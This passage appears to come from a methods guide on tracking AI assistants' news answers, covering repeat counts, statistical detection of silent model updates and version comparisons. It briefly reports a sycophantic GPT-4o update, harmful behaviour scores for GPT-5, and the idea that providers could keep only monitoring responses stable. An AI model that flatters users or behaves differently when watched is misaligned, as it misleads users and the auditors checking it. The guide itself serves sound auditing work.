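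- Both variances stay the same from round to round, and any real change affects all questions equally.
- The grader makes no errors. In practice, its mistakes add to the error in the score.

The third assumption often fails, because an update may improve answers to some questions and worsen answers to others. When it fails, the error of 0.55 points still applies to the average change on these 100 questions, but not to news questions in general. If the real changes had a variance of 0.01 across questions, the error for news questions in general would be about 1.1 points.

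The variances of 0.06 and 0.03 are invented, so a tracker should estimate its own in a pilot. It could ask 100 questions ten times each within an hour. For each question, it would multiply the share of correct answers by the share of wrong ones, then by 10/9 to correct for having only ten answers. The average of these 100 results is an estimate of the variance within questions. To estimate the variance between questions, it would calculate the variance of the 100 shares of correct answers and subtract a tenth of the estimated variance within questions.

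The pilot should use many questions of the kind the tracker will ask. In Busch-Geertsema and colleagues' test, differences between individual questions accounted for about two thirds of the variation in how stable the lists were, while topic, country and choice of assistant together accounted for less than 5%. Questions the researchers wrote themselves also produced more stable lists than questions from two existing collections. A pilot with a few neatly worded questions could therefore make an assistant look steadier than it is.

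### Why the published advice differs

Schulte and colleagues recommend at least seven repeats per question to track which brands an assistant mentions, and eight to track its sources. Żatuchin's results point to 15 to 25 repeats, the range Metaxa and Engler also suggest from their preliminary research. The two recommendations are for different questions, and seven or eight repeats are too few.

Schulte and colleagues wanted to estimate how often an assistant mentions a given brand, with a standard error below 0.10. They drew smaller samples from ten stored answers to each question and found an error of 0.081 with seven answers. But seven answers drawn from a set of ten will always resemble the whole set, so this method understates the error, as the researchers acknowledge. Their figure for a single answer was 0.37. Dividing that by the square root of seven, as one would for seven independent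 answers, gives 0.14. By the same calculation, getting below 0.10 takes about 14 answers, close to the bottom of the higher range.

Żatuchin asked how many repeats it takes to detect a difference between two sets of answers to one question. In simulations of how many brands an answer names, 15 to 25 repeats in each set gave an 80% chance of detecting a large difference, while five gave less than a 25% chance. A medium difference took 30 repeats or more. For answers graded right or wrong, a large difference would be something like a fall from 90% correct to 43% on a single question.

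Żatuchin's results need some caution because the author is affiliated with a company that sells a product based on the method, and parts of the first version turned out to rest on synthetic data. The corrected version withdraws its fixed recommendations and advises researchers to run a pilot instead. The range of 15 to 25 comes from a new simulation in that version.

Neither recommendation is a good target for a tracker's overall score. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% on one question would take about 200 repeats per round, but a panel of 100 questions can usually reveal an average fall of that size with one answer per question. The higher range is more useful for findings about a single question, such as whether an assistant has started to give the wrong voting deadline.

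Sometimes even 25 repeats are too few. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues tested how many repeats it takes to identify the item an assistant most often lists first. When one item was clearly ahead, eight repeats almost always identified it. When the top two were within ten percentage points of each other, eight repeats identified the leader about half the time, and 25 did so about 60% of the time. When the top items are this close, reporting how often each came first is more informative than naming a leader.

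For these reasons, Martinez in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) rejects seven or eight repetitions as a universal standard and recommends repeating a question until the confidence interval is narrow enough. Sielinski in *From Stochastic to Stable* (2026) proposes a similar rule for ranking cited websites, which is to stop when the ranking has settled and the differences between sites exceed the uncertainty. Anyone who uses such a rule to track answers should choose the required precision in advance, because repeating a question until a change appears will eventually produce one by chance.

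A stopping rule for news also needs a time limit. If the death toll rises during the repeats, differences between the earlier and later answers are no longer just ordinary variation, because the news itself has changed. It is better to send a fixed number of repeats within a few minutes and accept a wider uncertainty interval.

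## Detecting an unannounced change in the model

A provider can change a model without renaming it, and researchers who miss the change may attribute the resulting jump in scores to the news. In April 2025, for example, an update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days, and the model kept its name throughout. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that researchers who had tested GPT-4o days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

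Ristea and Mavroudis also tested whether a provider's own labels reveal when a model has changed. OpenAI includes a code called a system fingerprint with some responses, which is supposed to identify the configuration that produced the answer. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they sent the same request to six OpenAI model names and collected 69,600 codes. OpenAI returned between 37 and 223 different codes for each name, even for pinned versions, and no code made up more than 19% of a name's responses. A tracker that treated every new code as a new model would raise alarms constantly. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer interface, so outsiders have to look for changes in the model's output.

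### Comparing two batches of answers

To look for a change, a tracker can collect two batches of answers on different dates, with the same questions and settings, and test whether both come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, write the hypothesis of no change as:

P(*y* | *x*) = Q(*y* | *x*) for every question *x* and answer *y*

Here P is the probability of an answer on the first date, and Q is its probability on the second. The tracker should use control questions and switch search off, because otherwise a new article about the ferry could change the answers even if the model hasn't changed.

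A permutation test gives the probability, called the p-value, that two batches of answers would differ at least as much as they do if the model had not changed. Suppose a tracker asks a control question three times on Monday and three times on Friday. Monday's answers have 40, 42 and 44 words, and Friday's have 50, 53 and 56, so the averages differ by 11 words. If the model is the same, any three of the six answers were equally likely to be Monday's. There are 20 ways to choose three answers from six, and only two of them, the actual split and its reverse, give a difference of 11 words or more. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 10%.

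With three answers a day, the test can therefore never reach the usual 5% level, however much the two days' answers differ. With four a day, there are 70 possible splits, and complete separation gives a p-value of 2/70, or 2.9%. With ten a day, there are 184,756 splits, so programs usually try a random sample of them. The same shuffling works with any measure of the difference between two batches.

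### Word counts and other text features

*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compared simple features of generated texts, such as word count, reading ease and sentiment, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For every possible value of a feature, this test calculates the share of texts in each of two batches that are at or below that value. The test statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. If 30% of Monday's answers and 18% of Friday's have at most 50 words, and the gap is no larger at any other length, the statistic is 0.12. The test can therefore detect a change in the spread of lengths even if the average stays the same.

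The researchers had five older OpenAI models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, 22,000 texts each. Word count and the share of long words distinguished the models as well as more elaborate features did. The researchers also tested batches that mixed two models, because a provider could update a model while a tracker is still collecting texts. With 11,000 texts per batch, word count revealed a three-percentage-point difference in the mixture in 97% of comparisons, but never a two-point difference.

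Testing many features increases the risk of a false alarm. With eleven independent features, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 43%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. Fisher's method combines the p-values into one statistic, −2 times the sum of their logarithms, and assumes that the features are independent. With 11,000 texts per batch, both methods consistently detected a difference of four points, so testing many features without knowing which one will change loses little sensitivity.

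The test also detected two changes to the system prompt. Dima and colleagues had Llama 3 70B write 3,000 book reviews, then added a line that told it to ignore a description of itself as the "darkest and saddest" model. The average sentiment fell from 0.58 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1. A line about the "brightest and happiest" model also lowered the average, to 0.48, so the direction of the shift would have misled anyone trying to guess that instruction.

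### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues compare the wording of the answers directly, so they need far fewer of them. They count the positions at which two answers have the same word piece. "Eleven people died" and "Eleven people drowned" match in two of three positions, if each word is one piece. The distance between two batches is:

average match within the first batch + average match within the second − 2 × average match between the batches

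If answers match in 20 positions on average within each batch but in only 17 between batches, the distance is 6. If the average is 20 both within and between batches, the distance is zero. A permutation test then shows whether the distance is larger than chance would produce.

In simulations, models continued 25 short Wikipedia extracts about ten times each. The test compared the output of original models with that of copies that added a hidden watermark to the text or stored the model's numbers less precisely, which makes a model cheaper to run. It detected the altered copies in a median of 77.4% of trials.

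In summer 2024, researchers tested 31 endpoints that nine companies ran for Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes these models, so the researchers could run the originals for comparison. The test flagged 11 endpoints as different from the originals, and each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. One of the researchers, Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclose this and write that no provider saw the results before publication.

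No such original is available for ChatGPT or Claude. A tracker has to compare new responses with an earlier batch from the same endpoint, so it can detect only changes since that batch.

### Log probability tracking

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, made checks very cheap by using the log probabilities that some endpoints return with the text. These values fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so the method compares averages:

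1. Send the single letter "x" and request one word piece with its log probabilities.
2. Repeat this until there are, for example, ten responses from each period.
3. List every piece that appears in any response. Where a response lacks one of them, fill in the lowest log probability in that response.
4. Average each piece's log probability within each batch.
5. Calculate the absolute difference between the two averages for each piece, then average these differences.
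6. Use a permutation test to find the p-value.

Suppose three pieces have average log probabilities of −0.40, −1.60 and −2.50 in the first batch and −0.55, −1.30 and −2.50 in the second. The absolute differences are 0.15, 0.30 and 0, so the statistic is 0.15.

Further training usually alters all of a model's weights, so it tends to shift the response even to inputs unrelated to the news, such as the letter "x". Replacing "x" with a prompt of 33 word pieces improved detection by only about one percentage point.

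To compare methods, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models by training them further, removing some of their weights or adding random noise. The detection score in the table is the probability that a method gives stronger evidence of change for an altered model than for an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5. The costs are for sending every prompt once an hour for a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

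| Method | Prompts | Detection score | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 1 | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Multiple-choice algebra test | 100 | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals for log probability tracking (0.864 to 0.958) and the algebra test (0.802 to 0.944) overlap, so the difference in cost is much clearer than the difference in accuracy. Model Equality Testing probably did worse than in Gao and colleagues' simulations because many of the changes were tiny, such as a single step of training. Chauvin and colleagues designed the benchmark and the winning method, but published both, so others can repeat the comparison.

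The low price also comes with a delay, because at one request an hour, collecting ten new responses after a change takes ten hours. Text features are far more expensive. At the same prices, a batch of 11,000 texts as long as those from the newest OpenAI model in Dima and colleagues' test would cost nearly $40.

The main obstacle is access to log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

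### A field study of 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then followed 189 endpoints from ten providers hourly for more than four months in 2025. Each hour, they compared each endpoint's latest 24 responses with the previous 24. They reported a change only if the statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability because anyone can download a fixed copy. Fireworks had the highest rate, with nine changes in a combined 4.1 years of tracking, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none in 6.9 years.

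One of those OpenAI endpoints was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, for which Ristea and Mavroudis later collected 129 different system fingerprints. The two studies covered different months, but together they suggest that most code changes have little effect on the output.

In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about the changes they had found by then. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 37 changes were real. The high threshold makes false alarms unlikely, but it may have excluded smaller changes.

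### B3IT

B3IT is a method for detecting changes without log probabilities. It uses border inputs, a term from *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) for inputs on which two outputs are nearly equally likely. At a low temperature, a tiny change in the model can make one of those outputs much more likely than the other. If two outputs have equal scores and an update raises one score by 0.05, the probability of that output rises from 50% to 51% at a temperature of 1, but to 99% at a temperature of 0.01.

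To find border inputs, the program sends many very short inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one output. It then sends five of these another 50 times each and records how often each output appears. At every later check, it sends each of the five inputs three times and compares the output frequencies with the recorded ones. If an input that used to produce two outputs now produces only one, the model may have changed.

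Three attempts on a single input are weak evidence, because two equally likely outputs give three identical results a quarter of the time. With ten attempts, that happens 0.2% of the time. B3IT keeps the number of requests low by averaging over the five inputs.

On an expanded version of the earlier benchmark, with nine models, B3IT scored 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. A version of Model Equality Testing at temperature zero cost $67 a year to reach 0.88. Daily B3IT checks of 53 live endpoints over 23 days found lasting changes on eight. One matched Together AI's public changelog, which recorded that the company had redirected requests for an old Mistral model to a newer, larger one. This confirms that B3IT can detect a complete replacement, but the other seven changes have not been directly confirmed.

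In a separate search of 131 endpoints, the researchers found border inputs on 78%. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the program could not see the first word of output. The method also needs a temperature setting, which OpenAI does not offer for GPT-6 Astra. Without log probabilities, a tracker following that model would have to compare ordinary text, as Model Equality Testing does.

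### False alarms from hourly tests

Testing at the 5% level every hour would produce about 438 false alarms a year for an unchanged model. In Li's simulations of AI graders, repeating a standard test this way also made some true changes look easier to detect than they were. In one set of runs, 16 of the test's 60 detections came before the change.

A stricter limit reduces false alarms, but not enough on its own. An ordinary control chart raises an alarm when a reading is more than three standard deviations from normal. If the readings follow a bell curve, this happens by chance once in 370 readings, according to *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a guide from the software company SigmaXL. With hourly readings, that means one false alarm every 15 days for a single endpoint and about 12 a day across 189 endpoints, which helps explain why Chauvin and colleagues used such a high threshold.

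The Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0006% for each of a year's 8,760 tests. With ten answers per batch, the lowest possible p-value is 2/184,756, or about 0.001%, so the test could never raise an alarm.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, finds small lasting changes sooner by adding up the evidence. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives the formula for increases:

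new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + reading − *k*)

Each reading is measured in standard deviations above normal, and *k* is usually half the size of the change the tracker is meant to detect. A second total tracks decreases. According to SigmaXL, a *k* of 0.5 and an alarm limit of about 4.77 give an average of 370 readings between false alarms, the same as the ordinary chart.

Suppose the next six readings are 1.2, 0.8, 1.9, 1.4, 1.1 and 1.7. The total rises to 0.7, 1.0, 2.4, 3.3, 3.9 and 5.1, so the CUSUM chart raises an alarm at the sixth reading, although none of these readings would trigger an alarm on the ordinary chart. If a model's readings rise by one standard deviation and stay there, CUSUM takes about 10 readings on average to detect the change, and the ordinary chart takes about 44.

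The tracker can trade speed for fewer false alarms. By a standard approximation, raising the limit from 4.77 to 8 increases the average time between false alarms from 15 days to about 13 months when readings are hourly. Detecting a rise of one standard deviation then takes about 16 readings instead of 10.

These figures assume that readings are independent and follow a bell curve, so the tracker has to calibrate the limit on its own data. Li did this for a variant of CUSUM and reduced the share of unchanged streams of assistants' answers that set off false alarms to 8%. But the calibrated chart detected the switch to a slightly more lenient grader in only 8% of runs.

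A sequential test multiplies its evidence into a running total, as Li's test for graders does. One way to do this with permutation tests is to turn each p-value into a factor of 1/(2√*p*). A p-value of 1% gives a factor of 5, 25% gives 1, and 81% gives about 0.56. Two results of 1% in a row would raise the total from 1 to 25. Under the rule that Li's test and *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) both use to limit false alarms, a threshold of 20 keeps the chance of ever raising one for a given endpoint at or below 5%. For 189 endpoints, that means at most about nine false alarms on average over the whole period, instead of 12 a day. A threshold of 3,780 would keep the chance of even one false alarm across all the endpoints at or below 5%.

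This protection makes the test less sensitive. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) notes that a test designed for a sample size fixed in advance is usually better at detecting a real change at that sample size.

The guarantee also fails if, when nothing has changed, earlier results make later low p-values more likely. Hourly comparisons of overlapping 24-response windows have this problem, because one odd response affects many tests. Comparing every new batch with the same baseline can cause it too, since an unusual baseline makes all later batches look different. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports that sequential detectors raised an alarm in all 135 runs on real streams of forecasts, at every threshold tested. It recommends counting a detector's alarms on data known to be unchanged. A tracker could do this by running a downloaded open-weight model on its own server.

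Stability Monitor, which already runs continuously, combines permutation tests in a sequential test. It sends 800 short requests every few hours and compares the answers with a baseline (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*). In trials with hourly checks, it detected changes of model, software and numerical precision at the next check, but needed 18 checks to detect a small reduction in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025, it flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed.

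### What an alarm says about news answers

Parasail's change set off an alarm that may have no bearing on answers about the news, since the provider had changed its hardware and not the model. None of the four methods measures whether answers about current events got worse. Gao and colleagues found that their distance explained only 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on programming tasks. Two versions of a model can also have the same accuracy while making different mistakes.

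An assistant's answers can also get worse without triggering an alarm. A check that sends "x" to an endpoint with search off will not detect that the search index has stopped updating, and it may miss a fault that affects only some requests. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues mention faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks in 2025 and affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak. Even then, a tracker sending one request an hour would have received about four affected responses a day on average.

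Most of these methods do not work in a consumer app, which usually offers neither log probabilities nor a temperature setting. Tests based on ordinary text are possible if the tester can turn off search and memory, but they are slow. Wang and colleagues asked the apps 150 questions every three hours. At that pace, collecting the 250 answers for one batch of Model Equality Testing would take five hours, and collecting the 11,000 texts for a sensitive word-count test would take about nine days.

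Providers could also recognise monitoring requests and keep only their responses to those requests constant. Chauvin and colleagues think the risk to a provider's reputation would discourage this. A simpler way to block cheap checks is to refuse requests for very short outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models used through OpenRouter, although its own endpoint still accepted shorter requests.

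A news tracker can therefore use these methods to decide when to look more closely. After an alarm, it should repeat its control questions with search off and its news questions with search on, then compare the grades with those from before the alarm. Even if the grades stay within ordinary variation, the tracker should record the date of the alarm, because the same change may later turn out to have lowered grades on a particular topic.

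## Comparing two versions of an assistant

When a provider releases a new version of a model, researchers tracking the answers know roughly when the change happened and can test its effect. The cleanest test is to ask the old and new versions the same questions at the same time, which is possible only while the provider still offers both. That period can be short. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that providers retired four of the eight model endpoints in one study within ten weeks, so nobody can rerun it. Researchers should therefore compare the versions as soon as the new one appears.

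### Both versions in the same hour

In the best case, each version has a pinned name, and the tracker sends each question to both within seconds, in random order, with the same system prompt, search setting, reasoning setting and location. The two versions then search almost the same web, so a newly published article is unlikely to give either one an advantage. The graders should not know which version gave which answer.

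The tracker should also ask the old version every question a second time. The differences between the old version's two sets of answers show how much ordinary variation to expect.

Suppose a tracker asks 400 questions. Accuracy falls from 90% to 85.5%.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 330 | 30 | 360 |
| Old version wrong | 12 | 28 | 40 |
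| Total | 342 | 58 | 400 |

McNemar's test uses only the 42 questions that one version got right and the other got wrong. If the update had no effect on accuracy, a changed grade would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is:

(30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 7.71

This gives a p-value of about 0.006. An exact calculation of how often 42 coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 30 to 12 gives 0.008. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the exact version when there are fewer than 25 changes and otherwise uses a corrected approximation, which gives 0.009 here. Software can calculate the exact version for any number of changes, so a tracker may as well always use it.

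Both versions answered the same questions. A test that treats the two sets of answers as unrelated ignores this and allows for the new version getting harder questions by chance, so it gives a p-value of about 0.05. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish language model with Llama, uses McNemar's test because it accounts for both models answering the same questions. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in the example runs from about 1.4 to 7.6 points, so the size of the fall is much less certain than its direction.

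With 42 changes, a split of 28 to 14 is just significant at the 5% level, but 27 to 15 is not. *Judging the Judges* (2026) estimates that a comparison of 400 pairs needs roughly 40 to 50 changes, but the number needed depends on how one-sided the changes are. Six changes all in the same direction give a p-value of 0.03.

McNemar's test assumes that the questions are independent. If one bad article may have caused several new errors, the tracker can group questions about the same event and resample whole groups to calculate the confidence interval. If it asks each question several times, it can compare the two versions' shares of correct answers on each question and use a permutation test that randomly swaps the versions' results within each question.

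Testing many topics separately makes a false alarm more likely. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, reports how many questions each method "broke" and "fixed", and applies the Holm correction to 36 comparisons. This correction compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by 36, the next with 5% divided by 35, and so on until one exceeds its limit. If the example were the clearest result among twelve topics, its p-value of 0.006 would be above the limit of 0.004 (5% divided by 12). The main comparison should be chosen before the test.

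### Changed answers behind a flat average

An update can change many answers without changing average accuracy. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls a change from right to wrong a negative flip and the reverse a positive flip. The negative flip rate is the share of all questions that go from right to wrong, or 7.5% in the example. If the update had instead broken 20 answers and fixed 20, accuracy would have stayed at 90% and McNemar's test would have found no difference in accuracy. But if most of the broken answers were about voting deadlines and most of the fixed ones were about football, the new version would be worse on the questions that matter most.

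Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same medical licensing exam questions. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, but 27.9% of its answers changed. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, and 12.2% of its answers changed. Some of those changes may have been from one wrong answer to another, so the figures imply only that between 4.2% and 8.2% of GPT-4's answers went from right to wrong.

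Ordinary variation accounts for some changes. With the within-question variance of 0.03 from the earlier example, about 24 grades would change if an unchanged assistant answered the same 400 questions twice. Chen and colleagues measured this variation in GPT-3.5 using an opinion survey. When they asked the same version twice, 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% differed, so most of the difference came from the update.

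Grading answers only as right or wrong also misses some changes, such as when both versions are wrong but give different answers. *MUSCLE* (2024), a method for making model updates more consistent, adds measures for these cases. The examples below show how a tracker might sort changes, using invented answers about the ferry accident from when the official count was eleven.

| Kind of change | Old version | New version | Grade |
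|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Eleven people died | Nine people died | Right to wrong |
| Refusal | Eleven people died | I can't discuss this accident | Right to wrong |
| Tone | The coastguard reports eleven deaths so far | Eleven people died, and the count is final | Right both times |
| Sourcing | Eleven people died (cites the coastguard) | Eleven people died (cites an anonymous blog) | Right both times |
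| Different error | Nine people died | Thirteen people died | Wrong both times |

Sorting the newly wrong answers by type of error can change the explanation for a fall in accuracy. If 18 of the 30 newly wrong answers are refusals, and none of the 12 newly right ones replaced a refusal, then the update introduced 12 factual mistakes and corrected 12. The new version makes no more factual mistakes than the old one, but it refuses more often. Tone and sourcing should be checked separately in the 330 answers that stayed right, and changes in each should be compared with the variation between the old version's two runs. This is especially important for sourcing because cited links change a lot between identical requests.

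Results by topic can be just as revealing. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) gave 25 programming tasks to seven versions of Claude in its web interface. Results on database and login code stayed stable across versions, but results on tasks that required a fixed data format got worse in some newer versions. They ran each task by hand only three to five times, so the study supports sorting results by task more than it supports any ranking of the versions.

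### When the two versions cannot run side by side

After a provider withdraws a version, the tracker can still compare that version's stored answers with the new version's. Both sets should come from control questions asked with search off, and the same grader should mark them. McNemar's test still works, but it cannot separate the effect of the update from the effects of anything else that changed between the two dates.

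A third model that stays available helps separate the effect of an update from other changes between the two test dates. Suppose the old version scored 90% in June and the new one scored 84% in August, while a pinned model from another company went from 88% to 86% on the same questions. The assistant's score fell by six points and the pinned model's by two, so the best estimate of the update's effect is a fall of four points. This assumes that the pinned model stayed the same and that whatever else changed affected both products equally. The adjustment also adds the pinned model's ordinary variation to the result.

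Resending old questions to a supposedly unchanged version is a similar check. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how readily models give in to users, did this after a month. Of 41 comparisons, 2 showed a significant difference, about what chance would produce at the 5% level. But in one condition, Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers to identical requests had shifted by 29 percentage points, so the researchers collected that model's answers again. Without the check, they could have mistaken the shift for a result of their experiment.

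The provider of a consumer app may move users to a new version gradually. If 40% of a tracker's accounts have the new version and it scores five points lower, the overall score falls by only two points. The tracker should use the stored model labels to analyse each version separately. If the app does not show a label, the tracker should mark the whole changeover period on the chart and compare the weeks before and after it. Chishti and colleagues, who had only visible model names and timestamps, saw code from Claude Sonnet 4 pass a test one day and fail it the next. They suggested an unannounced change, but with so few runs the difference could have been ordinary variation.

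A gradual changeover can also be useful, because some accounts have the old version while others have the new one. But the first accounts to switch are often paid ones, so the tracker should compare how each group's scores changed, not just their scores on one day.

Sometimes the app offers both versions. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users soon after it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and Kirgis and colleagues tested both in ChatGPT that autumn. GPT-4o scored about three times as high as GPT-5 for harmful behaviour in the app, but 6.5 times as high through the endpoints. Comparing versions through the endpoints may therefore show the correct direction of a change but misstate its size.

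### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

Chen and colleagues had the best available conditions for comparing versions, since OpenAI offered the March and June versions through its endpoint at the same time. Their study still led to a long argument over what the results meant.

The best-known result came from a test with prime numbers. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of 500 primes in March but only 2.4% in June. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They tested 500 composite numbers, which can be divided into smaller factors. The March version almost always called these prime, and the June version almost always called them composite. Narayanan and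 Kapoor concluded that both versions were mostly guessing and that the update had changed the guess from "prime" to "composite".

A revised version of the study includes 500 composite numbers, and on the combined set GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version called 98.7% of all the numbers composite, so it scored barely better than it would have by giving the same answer every time. This agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, but the March score agrees less well, because if the March version still recognised 97.6% of the primes, it must have recognised about 70% of the composites to reach 84%.

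The choice of composites probably explains the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor multiplied two primes and left out any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. The March version could apparently spot the easy composites but not the hard ones.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. When it asked GPT-4 to think step by step, answers averaged 638 characters in March and about four in June, because the June version skipped the steps. Without that instruction, accuracy was 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June, so the gap between the versions shrank from 33 points to 9. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the March version often listed possible factors without trying them. Chen and colleagues checked eight of its answers by hand and found the logic mostly sound and seven conclusions correct, but eight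 answers are too few to resolve the disagreement.

The code test had a different problem. On 50 easy programming exercises, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The prompt asked for code only, but the June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct. In the revised study, which removes the extra text, the share of working programs rises from 52% to 70% between the two versions. GPT-4 had probably improved at the exercises, although it had become worse at following the instruction to give only code.

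A change in formatting can also look like an improvement. On questions that required several Wikipedia searches, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because the search software could not read the March version's replies. A news tracker that uses a program to find a letter, number or "yes" in each answer faces the same risk. Someone should read a sample of the new version's raw answers before the tracker publishes a change.

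Narayanan and Kapoor's main point was that capability differs from behaviour, because a model can have an ability and not show it in response to a particular prompt. They argued that companies rarely repeat the expensive training that gives a model its abilities, but often adjust its behaviour with cheaper training afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) later wrote that the findings gave no evidence of lost ability, but that slightly different prompts were needed to bring it out.

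The objection undermines the headline claim that GPT-4 had become less capable, but not the finding that its answers had changed, which Narayanan and Kapoor accept. They also acknowledge that a change in behaviour can affect users in much the same way as a loss of capability. Behaviour matters most for a news tracker, because a voter who gets the wrong deadline is not helped if the model can answer a differently worded question correctly. But before reporting that a version has become worse at a subject, the tracker should try a few other wordings on both versions. If the gap disappears, it was specific to the original wording.

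Some of the largest changes had little to do with ability. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the opinion survey's questions in March and 22.1% in June, when it often replied that it had no personal opinions.

*ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT month by month. ChatGPT's score for recognising emotions in text rose from 24.9% in June to 28.9% in July, then fell to 25.1% in September, a change that a comparison of only June and September would have missed. The developer Simon Willison (2023) argued that the missing documentation was the larger problem, and asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed every few months without release notes.

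### Repeat tests under one model name

Kirgis and colleagues found an even larger change in GPT-5. They tested the endpoint `gpt-5-chat-latest` in early October 2025 and compared the results with those of SpiralBench, a public test that had used the same endpoint name in mid-August. Both tests used 20-turn conversations that began with the same 14 opening messages, and GPT-5 graded both. In August, harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing, by about ten to one. By October, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by roughly the same margin.

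The results for GPT-4o hardly changed, so a difference in how the two teams ran the test is a less likely explanation. However, Kirgis and colleagues claim too much when they write that the version had stayed the same. The name had stayed the same, but according to OpenAI, it was an alias for whichever version of GPT-5 was in ChatGPT at the time. The size of the reversal is also uncertain, because another set of October scores in the paper, apparently from the human graders, puts helpful behaviour ahead by only about 2.6 to 1.

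A change under a pinned name would be more surprising, but *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports one for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The study measured how strongly the model's judgments as a grader influenced another AI system's preferences. The average over eight runs was 1.18 in May 2026, but in June all eight runs gave exactly zero. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation, but a fault in the test program could also produce eight identical zeros. The raw replies from June would help show which it was.

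*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on moral dilemmas in June and again in August, using a model name that Anthropic describes as a fixed version. With reasoning off, the effect of the order of the options roughly halved, from 0.176 to 0.091, while the effect of asking whether the model approved or opposed stayed at 0.273. The model also began to refuse two dilemmas about animals. With reasoning set to low, it reasoned before 59% of its answers in June and none in August.

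The halving was measured on only 11 matched groups of questions, though two larger comparisons showed a similar drop. Anthropic says the systems serving a fixed version can cause "minor differences", but Huang could not identify the cause of the drop. A single score that averaged these measures could have hidden the change. Huang recommends repeating some matched questions whenever data come from different periods.

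### A calibrated comparison

No one established beforehand how small a change these repeat tests could detect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) treats a version test as a measuring instrument that needs checking before anyone trusts its readings. Kaplan tested two small open models with questions such as whether they would take more resources than a task needs. The method has four parts that a news tracker could copy.

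1. Run a null test. Each model answered every question twice, so any difference was due to chance. On the questions about self-interest, two samples from the same model typically differed by about three points.
2. Create changes of known size. Kaplan trained copies of the models on medical advice, of which between 0% and 100% was harmful. A news tracker could do something simpler and replace a quarter of an assistant's answers with those of a model that scores 20 points lower. The test should then find a fall of about five points.
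3. State the smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. With 400 questions and 42 changed grades, that is about 4.5 points, the size of the fall in the example.
4. When a test finds no change, state how large a change it could have missed. Kaplan gives the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval.

If the next update breaks 20 of the 400 answers and fixes 18, accuracy falls by half a percentage point, with a 90% confidence interval from a fall of 3.0 points to a gain of 2.0. The tracker can then report that any change in accuracy was probably smaller than three points, which is more informative than "no significant change".

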